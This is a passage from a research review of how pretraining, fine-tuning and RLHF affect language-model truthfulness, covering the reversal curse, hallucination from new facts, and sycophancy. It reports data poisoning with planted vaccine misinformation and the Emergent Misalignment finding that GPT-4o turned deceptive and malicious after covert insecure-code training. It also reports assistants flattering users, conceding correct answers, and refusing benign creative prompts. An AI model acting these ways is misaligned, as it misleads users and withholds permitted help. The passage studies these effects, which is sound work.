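Berglund and colleagues tried to fix the models' failure to reverse facts learned in training. They changed the training settings, used Llama instead of GPT-3, enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, and added other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. None of these changes helped. But the models could easily reverse a fact if the prompt itself contained it, so they were capable of the logic.

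Berglund and colleagues suggest, though only as a sketch, that the reversal curse comes from the training objective. Training on "A is B" lowers −log p(B | A), and the update can do this by adding information about B to the network's representation of A. The loss doesn't require the network to predict A from B, so the representation of B may stay as it was. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the objective, which should weaken the curse if the explanation is right.

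*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. GLM got about 80% of the reversed facts right, and Llama got 0%. The models also differ in other ways, so a second experiment provides better evidence. In it, a modified training objective raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta (2024) instead changed the training text. They trained models on every passage twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but the names intact. These models did far better on reversal tests than models given standard training with the same total computation. The curse weakens when models are trained to predict in both directions, so it isn't a fixed limit of language models.

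How much this matters for ordinary questions is less clear. When asked about 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer). Given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Berglund and colleagues didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. But Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

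Golovneva and colleagues argue that training on more web text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. A newer model that reasons before answering could list likely celebrities and recall the mother of each, so it could find the right answer while still having the curse.

### Truthful and untruthful sources

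In the experiments so far, the training text never contradicted itself. Web text does, and a model that always gave the most frequent claim would repeat popular misconceptions. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes the persona hypothesis, which is that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn these features, infer from a prompt what kind of source it is continuing, and answer as that kind of source would, even when a different claim is more frequent.

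The researchers tested whether this depends on the training data by inventing a set of arithmetic facts. Each line gave a source, an operator, two numbers and a result. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to be the true one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, while untruthful sources used subtraction and gave 1.

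They trained a four-layer network from scratch on each of two versions of this world. In the first, sources A and B were truthful about nearly everything and C about almost nothing. In the second, each of the three was truthful about two of the four operators, with little overlap. Both versions also contained sources D to G, which ranged from untruthful to truthful but appeared with only three of the operators. They wanted to see what the network would predict for these sources on the fourth operator.

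In the first world, the network predicted that G, the most truthful of the four, would also be truthful about the new operator, and that D would be untruthful. In the second, there was no clear pattern, and the network predicted that even G would be untruthful. The two worlds differed only in how A, B and C behaved, so the grouping of sources in the data caused the difference in predictions.

But the network learned which sources agree, which isn't quite the same as learning what is true. Because the researchers had chosen the true readings at random, swapping the labels "true" and "false" would have left the same kind of pattern to learn. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that they labelled every source explicitly, made true and false answers equally easy to compute, and had truthful sources agree on almost everything. Web text is much messier in all three respects, so the experiment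 shows that a truthful persona can form but doesn't show that large models have one.

To test a larger model, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its share of truthful answers on the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on false answers instead cut it to 10%. Because the questions have no facts in common, they attribute these changes to a general persona. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may simply have learned to say it more.

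A separate test of 83 misconceptions supports this suspicion. Training on true answers raised truthfulness from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. So the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn a general tendency towards falsehood than that it can learn one towards truth.

A model could also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage contained definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings, the first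 used only when the definition matched the answers and the second only when it contradicted them.

The second stage contained only new definitions, some with the reliable string and others with the unreliable one. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had the reliable string. The strings were random, so the model can only have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but clear over 20 runs. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size.

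One result doesn't fit the idea of trust in the paper's title. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best with definitions that carried a third string it had never seen before. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to credit the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result, although the model did best with the reliable string when they combined the two stages.

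In this experiment, a source counts as reliable if it helps predict the rest of the training text. A model that learns this way should discount a lone source of false claims, but not a myth that hundreds of websites repeat, because a page that repeats the myth helps predict those websites. If large models learn this way from web text, that would help explain why imitative falsehoods persist.

### Planted misinformation

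False statements can also do harm when they are rare overall but concentrated on one subject. In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting medical misinformation in the Pile, a large public training collection. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 AI-written articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

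The effect of the planted articles depends mainly on their share of the text about vaccines, not of the whole collection, so the result is less strange than the 0.001% figure suggests. If vaccines were the subject of 0.01% of the text, for instance, the planted articles would make up a tenth of the text about vaccines.

NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, says that common medical benchmarks failed to detect the altered models. A good average score is therefore little reassurance about a particular claim, and an investigator who suspects that a model has learned a falsehood from its training text has to ask the model about that subject. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the increase doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get one.

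### Does the effect survive later training?

Most people use models that have gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could weaken what the models learned in pretraining. A clean test would be to train two models on different documents, give both the same later training, and measure their honesty with a benchmark like MASK. Such experiments appear to be rare, but two from 2026 each include part of this design.

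*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 2 1B, only one of which had been trained on certain documents, once each. Both versions then went through the same later training, which consisted of SFT, direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model) and two stages of RLVR. About 89% of the documents' average statistical trace survived, but the documents with the strongest traces before later training were often not the ones with the strongest traces afterwards (correlation 0.32). So later training doesn't erase the effect of training on a document even once, but such a trace needn't change any answer or make it less honest.

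*Teach reality, not ethics* measured behaviour instead. The 2026 experiment continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on documents about the shared welfare of humans, nature and AI. In 40 scenarios that invited it to sacrifice one of the three, the model found the option that protected all of them 33 times, compared with 22 before the extra training. A control model, trained on the same amount of similarly careful writing without the welfare content, found it only 17 times. The content of the documents therefore mattered, not just the extra training. But this was a single run on a small test, and a model that chooses well in such scenarios may still state falsehoods.

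## Fine-tuning experiments: new facts, wrong answers and tone

People or other models write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually without checking what the base model knows, so some answers state facts that the model never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that such examples teach a model to make things up. The model can't base these answers on anything it knows, so it learns to give specific, confident answers without that knowledge, and it does the same on other questions. Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021.

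If this is right, the same example can harm one model but not another, depending on what each learned in pretraining. Researchers testing this therefore first have to find out which facts their base model has learned.

### Sorting known from unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions covered facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each starting with four other randomly chosen questions and their answers. The model answered every prompt once with deterministic decoding and 16 times with random sampling, for a total of 170 answers per question.

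| Category | 10 deterministic answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

For example, the model sometimes correctly named Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District and sometimes named Belmopan, so this fact is classed as "maybe known". If the model had been asked only once, the fact would have seemed either known or unknown, depending on the prompt.

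The unknown category holds up well. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Learning new facts costs old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on questions about other facts, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose.

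A set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so a lack of useful examples could have caused the drop. To check, the researchers deleted the unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. When they stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, deleting those examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained on unknown facts did clearly worse than those trained without them.

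The difference comes from how slowly the model learned the unknown facts. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy across all the training sets and passes:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. When the model was trained on such a set, its accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

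A similar formula fitted questions about seven kinds of relation absent from the training sets, although the coefficients were less than half as large. So learning where unfamiliar places are can cause a model to make mistakes about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman suggested.

Accuracy also fell on facts the model had reliably recalled before fine-tuning. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy on "highly known" test facts was 56%, compared with 96% at early stopping. A habit of guessing doesn't obviously explain this drop, because a model that can still recall the right answer doesn't need to guess.

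Training on maybe-known facts gave better overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on highly known ones (40.5%), mainly because the model got better at other maybe-known facts. Fine-tuning can apparently make facts easier to retrieve even if it doesn't teach them.

Even this kind of training can make a model less reliable on facts it knew well. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, fine-tuned two open models on maybe-known facts alone and then sorted all the facts again. About 21% of the highly known facts dropped to a lower category for Qwen2-7B, and 14% for Llama 3 8B. One wrong answer in ten is enough to move a fact out of the top category, and some facts changed category when a model was retested without training. The researchers still attribute a significant part of the changes to fine-tuning.

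### What sets the form of a guess

A model that doesn't know an answer could name something plausible, pick a letter at random or abstain. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it copies whatever the fine-tuning data did with unfamiliar questions. If the model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess", a single distribution P over answers that minimises

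Σ L(P, sᵢ)

over the unfamiliar examples i, where sᵢ is the target answer and L the loss.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread, while those of the model trained on the second approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

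They tested abstention on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They trained one model on the true answers, a second with "I don't know" as the target for every unfamiliar question, and a third with the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned regardless of familiarity. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model increasingly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly abstained. The third abstained about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer. So the "I don't know" examples have to match the gaps in the particular model's knowledge.

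Kang and colleagues also compared pairs of reinforcement learning runs that differed only in the reward for abstaining. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one run, abstaining also lost 3 points, so it scored the same as a wrong answer, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, and the model guessed when questions were unfamiliar. In the other, abstaining earned 0, and the model learned to abstain. This comparison directly tests Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, and the result supports it. But it used one small model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much scoring contributes to guessing by current assistants.

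Gekhman and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the target answers. In the training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, they replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". At early stopping, right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all test questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Training past that point no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. That could be because the model had learned to abstain, or because it didn't have to learn new facts.

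### Why new facts displace old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) try to explain why fine-tuned models give wrong answers to questions they answered correctly before fine-tuning. They use "hallucination" only for these errors, which excludes guesses about facts the model never learned.

Researchers repeated the earlier experiment with newer open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. During the first one or two passes through the training set, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left out the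 unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Copied behaviour: SFT rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer without regard to what it knows. The losses should then be similar whatever the unknown facts are about.
- Limited capacity: the network has room for only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. The losses should then grow with the number of new facts and affect all old facts about equally.
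- Interference: learning a fact about one subject also changes the answers about subjects that the network represents in a similar way. The losses should then depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

To distinguish between these explanations, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell more than four points, whether there were a thousand new facts or a million.

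The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the network's representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. They then trained the network on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
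|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the similarity existed before training and the losses followed it step by step. The results rule out a simple capacity limit in this setting, though a million facts may not have come close to filling the network. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million of these facts take less than eight million bits, which is little for a network with 1.5 billion parameters.

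Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect by treating the network as a memory that links each subject to an answer. Let k be the network's representation of a subject and u the output direction that favours an answer. A training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the network represents the two names similarly. One such push rarely matters, but after thousands of them a wrong country can overtake Italy.

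The formula predicts which facts are most at risk better than it predicts how many the model will lose. Random identifiers had a non-negligible similarity of 0.45 to real cities, yet they did almost no harm. Kaplan and colleagues therefore describe their theory as qualitative.

### Fine-tuning without forgetting

If learning new facts causes the damage, a developer who only wants to teach a format could prevent the model from learning any. Kaplan and colleagues tried this by training only some of the weights. A network has attention layers and feed-forward layers, and the feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge.

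| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The attention-only run is also evidence against copied behaviour as the cause of the lost facts. Half of its training examples still rewarded the model for answering questions it couldn't answer, yet the model lost almost none of the facts it knew.

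Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts and keep old ones. The researchers first trained on known facts for one pass and saved a copy of the model. They then trained on known and unknown facts together, minimising the usual loss plus a penalty for departing from the copy's probabilities for each token. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about two points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary SFT. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well. The theory accounts for this, since a change matters through its effect on the answers, and a small change in the weights can still have a large effect.

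Real instruction data rarely consists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Standard SFT lowered held-out factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The peak includes early gains from learning the format, so measuring from it makes the drop look larger. Standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below the base model. Interference therefore seems to occur in ordinary instruction tuning, but it is much milder than in the experiments designed to cause it.

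Self-distillation didn't make the model a worse assistant. A judge model preferred its responses 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the standard version, 47% for the version with attention-only training and 39% for the base model.

### Removing claims the model can't recall

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) changed the training answers instead of the training method. The paper calls this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, and its most successful version is Recall Rewrite. The experiments used 3,468 prompts and human-written responses from the public collection OASST1, with Qwen3-4B as the base model.

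A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims passed this test. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

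Becker and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Evidence supported 36% of the claims from the model trained on the original responses and 56% of those from the Recall Rewrite model. But the Recall Rewrite model refused 252 times, compared with 4 for the other model, and made about half as many supported claims (2,561 compared with 5,061). These figures imply that it made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with about 9,000 for the other model.

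The main measure, FActScore, doesn't show this trade-off because it counts a refusal as fully supported. The score rose from 34 to 76, and refusals account for much of the gain. They were usually appropriate, since almost all were about subjects on which the ordinary model had made things up. But the model sometimes refused unnecessarily, turning down 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

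A simpler method, training the base model on its own responses, didn't help. Those responses already contained invented claims, so the training rewarded the model for repeating them.

The comparison between original and rewritten responses changes several things at once, including how many refusals the model sees in training. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment in which every training set contained answers to the same 1,777 prompts and refusals of the same 302. The sets differed only in the share of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. The table gives the results for biographies.

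| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Unknown claims in the training answers therefore make a model less reliable. Raising the proportion of unknown claims from none to half made a big difference, but raising it from half to all made almost none. On a second test, which covered about 500 varied subjects, the shares were 84.7% with no unknown claims, 78.7% with half and 79.0% with all.

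The jump in refusals fits what Kang and colleagues found. Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, but refusing corresponded to not knowing only in the first. The other two also contained many confident answers full of claims the model couldn't recall, so a lack of knowledge was a poor predictor of when to refuse.

The average number of claims per training answer still varied, from 16.5 in the first set to 12.6 in the last, because unknown claims were scarcer than known ones. The experiment also covers only one base model and one dataset, and the result needs repeating on the much larger datasets that developers use.

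### Two kinds of error

Kaplan and colleagues argue against copied behaviour as the main cause of hallucinations from fine-tuning, while Becker and colleagues' results support that explanation. The two papers are compatible because they count different errors. Kaplan and colleagues test only facts that the model reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues ask about many obscure people, about whom the base model probably held little information that fine-tuning could erase, and their method works largely by getting the model to refuse to answer.

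Schulman's hypothesis is about questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, and Kaplan and colleagues' test excludes those questions. Their results show that copied behaviour doesn't explain why a model loses facts, but a model could keep every fact and still learn to make up answers to other questions. Attention-only training might produce such a model, because it preserved the known facts while still rewarding the model for answering questions whose answers it hadn't learned.

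Errors spread to new kinds of relation. Gekhman and colleagues attributed this to a habit of guessing, but interference can also explain it. If the network represents the subjects of two relations similarly, learning about one relation could disturb the other.

Researchers could measure both causes by fine-tuning one base model on unknown facts about name-like subjects and another on unknown facts about random identifiers. They could then test each model on well-known facts and on real people it has no information about. If interference is a cause, only the first model should lose known facts. If the copied behaviour generalises, both models should guess about the unfamiliar people instead of abstaining.

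### False and harmful examples

The example answers in these experiments were mostly true. Fine-tuning a model on false answers can make it less truthful about unrelated subjects too, as Joshi and colleagues found with Alpaca.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning spread more dramatically to other behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

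Their most informative control used equally insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant harming an unsuspecting user in the examples. This fits the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues.

The questions behind the 20% figure mostly asked for opinions, wishes or advice, so it is not a rate of factual errors. A model with a malicious persona might state a falsehood even though it still has the right answer, which would make it dishonest as well as untruthful. Interference makes a model untruthful but not dishonest, at least if the model no longer gives the right answer to any neutral question. A benchmark like MASK can distinguish the two cases.

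### Training for warmth

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when the examples are meant to change only its tone. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had a language model rewrite the responses in real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten conversations. The training set had only 1,617 conversations, according to their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

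The researchers compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The article's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes these results poorly because all four increases were below 10.

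The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was wider when the user expressed sadness (11.9 points) or a mistaken belief (11 points). In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that they think he did. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one replies that many people believe it and that declassified documents support the idea. Only part of the 11-point gap reflects greater sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was already about seven points higher when the user expressed no belief.

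Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. A general loss of ability explains little of the effect, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm responses were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points.

In their most important control, they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so the fine-tuning procedure alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. But a cold rewrite also makes responses more direct, which might itself improve accuracy and so hide damage from other features of the training data.

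*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used controls trained on the same data to separate these effects. It attributes much of the decline after fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to distribution shift, meaning that the training responses differ from what the model would otherwise write. Similarly, Gemini's accuracy dropped sharply when Irpan and colleagues trained it on an older model's responses. Warmth may therefore explain less of the decline than the comparison with cold models suggests.

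Warmth itself probably accounts for at least some of the decline. The preprint reports that merely instructing two of the models to be warm also raised their error rates, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, although the effect was less consistent than with fine-tuning. Distribution shift in the training data can't explain that result, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy weakened factual recall and honesty about the model's own beliefs, so some of the decline remains when the model doesn't learn by imitating someone else's responses.

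## Rewards learned from human preferences

Any step of RLHF can make a model less truthful. Raters may choose a false answer, the reward model may learn the wrong pattern from sound choices, or optimisation may favour false answers that the reward model scores highly. The model may also have agreed with mistaken users before RLHF began.

### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. The assistants' feedback on an argument, a poem or a maths solution was more positive if the user claimed to like it and more negative if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

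The assistants also backed down when challenged. After each answer, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Some assistants then replaced a right answer with a wrong one, even when they had rated themselves highly confident in the right one.

The assistants may have treated the user's doubt as evidence, so a test with famous poems is more informative. Sharma and colleagues first checked that each assistant could name a poem's author, then asked it to analyse the poem in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it.

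Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, but the assistants also shared other training stages. To find out whether the feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues looked at what raters had chosen.

### What raters prefer

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature mattered:

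P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures the feature's effect, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether raters preferred an answer. But no single feature changed the probability of that preference by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. The analysis didn't record whether the user was right, and when the user is right, raters should prefer answers that agree.

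*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides this missing information for three collections. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how far each answer agreed with the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than the rejected answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

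| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

So raters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Its users clearly favoured answers that endorsed bad moral or interpersonal claims.

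Even raters' sound choices could mislead a reward model. If users in a collection are mostly right, raters will mostly have good reasons to prefer responses that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the three collections to test it.

Raters also make mistakes. Sharma and colleagues wrote up 266 misconceptions as user messages and paired answers that corrected the user with convincing answers that agreed. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They were judging replies to someone else's misconception, so their mistakes came from being unable to tell which answer was true, rather than from being flattered.

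The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar flaw. It scored an answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections may also have scored lower partly because they were short.

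Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, a bias that averaging over more raters would not remove. They propose how to look for this effect but haven't measured it.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the reward changes the model's behaviour. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before RLHF, usually after SFT. The penalty for drifting from π₀ is weighted by 1/β here, not by β as before, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. The ideal solution is

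π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^{βr(x, y)} / Z

where Z is the average of e^{βr(x, y)} over the starting model's answers and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Optimisation thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose the user holds a false view, and let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A under the new model is the starting model's average of A · e^{βr}, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of A gives

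change in agreement = Cov(A, e^{βr}) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so optimisation raises agreement with the false view exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward covary positively.

The case with only two answers is easy to calculate. The starting model agrees with probability p, agreement earns r₁ and correction earns r₀. After optimisation the probability of agreeing is

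p′ = p·e^{βr₁} / (p·e^{βr₁} + (1 − p)·e^{βr₀})

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ cancels the denominator:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^{β(r₁ − r₀)} · p / (1 − p)

Optimisation therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{β(r₁ − r₀)}. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, the odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If agreement gets a reward of 1 and correction gets 0, then at β = 1 the odds rise to 0.43 × 2.72 ≈ 1.16, and agreement rises to about 54%. At β = 2 it reaches 76%. If the rewards were swapped, agreement would fall to 14% at β = 1, so the same procedure makes a model more or less sycophantic depending on which answer scores higher.

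The gap in reward comes from the raters. Reward models usually assume that raters choose the agreeing answer with probability q = σ(r₁ − r₀), known as the Bradley–Terry model. Solving for the gap gives

r₁ − r₀ = ln(q / (1 − q))

A gap of 1 means raters choose the agreeing answer about 73% of the time. If they choose it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, and at β = 1 the model's agreement rises from 30% to 39%. At β = 5 it rises to 76%, so strong optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour.

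With more than two answers, the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over pairs determines which group has the higher average reward, so a group can win most comparisons and still have the lower average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of the correction. Weak optimisation favours the group with the higher average reward, but under strong optimisation a few answers with very high scores can reverse this.

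Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because an agreeing answer can seem kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The large gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, although the three collections also differ in their prompts and instructions.

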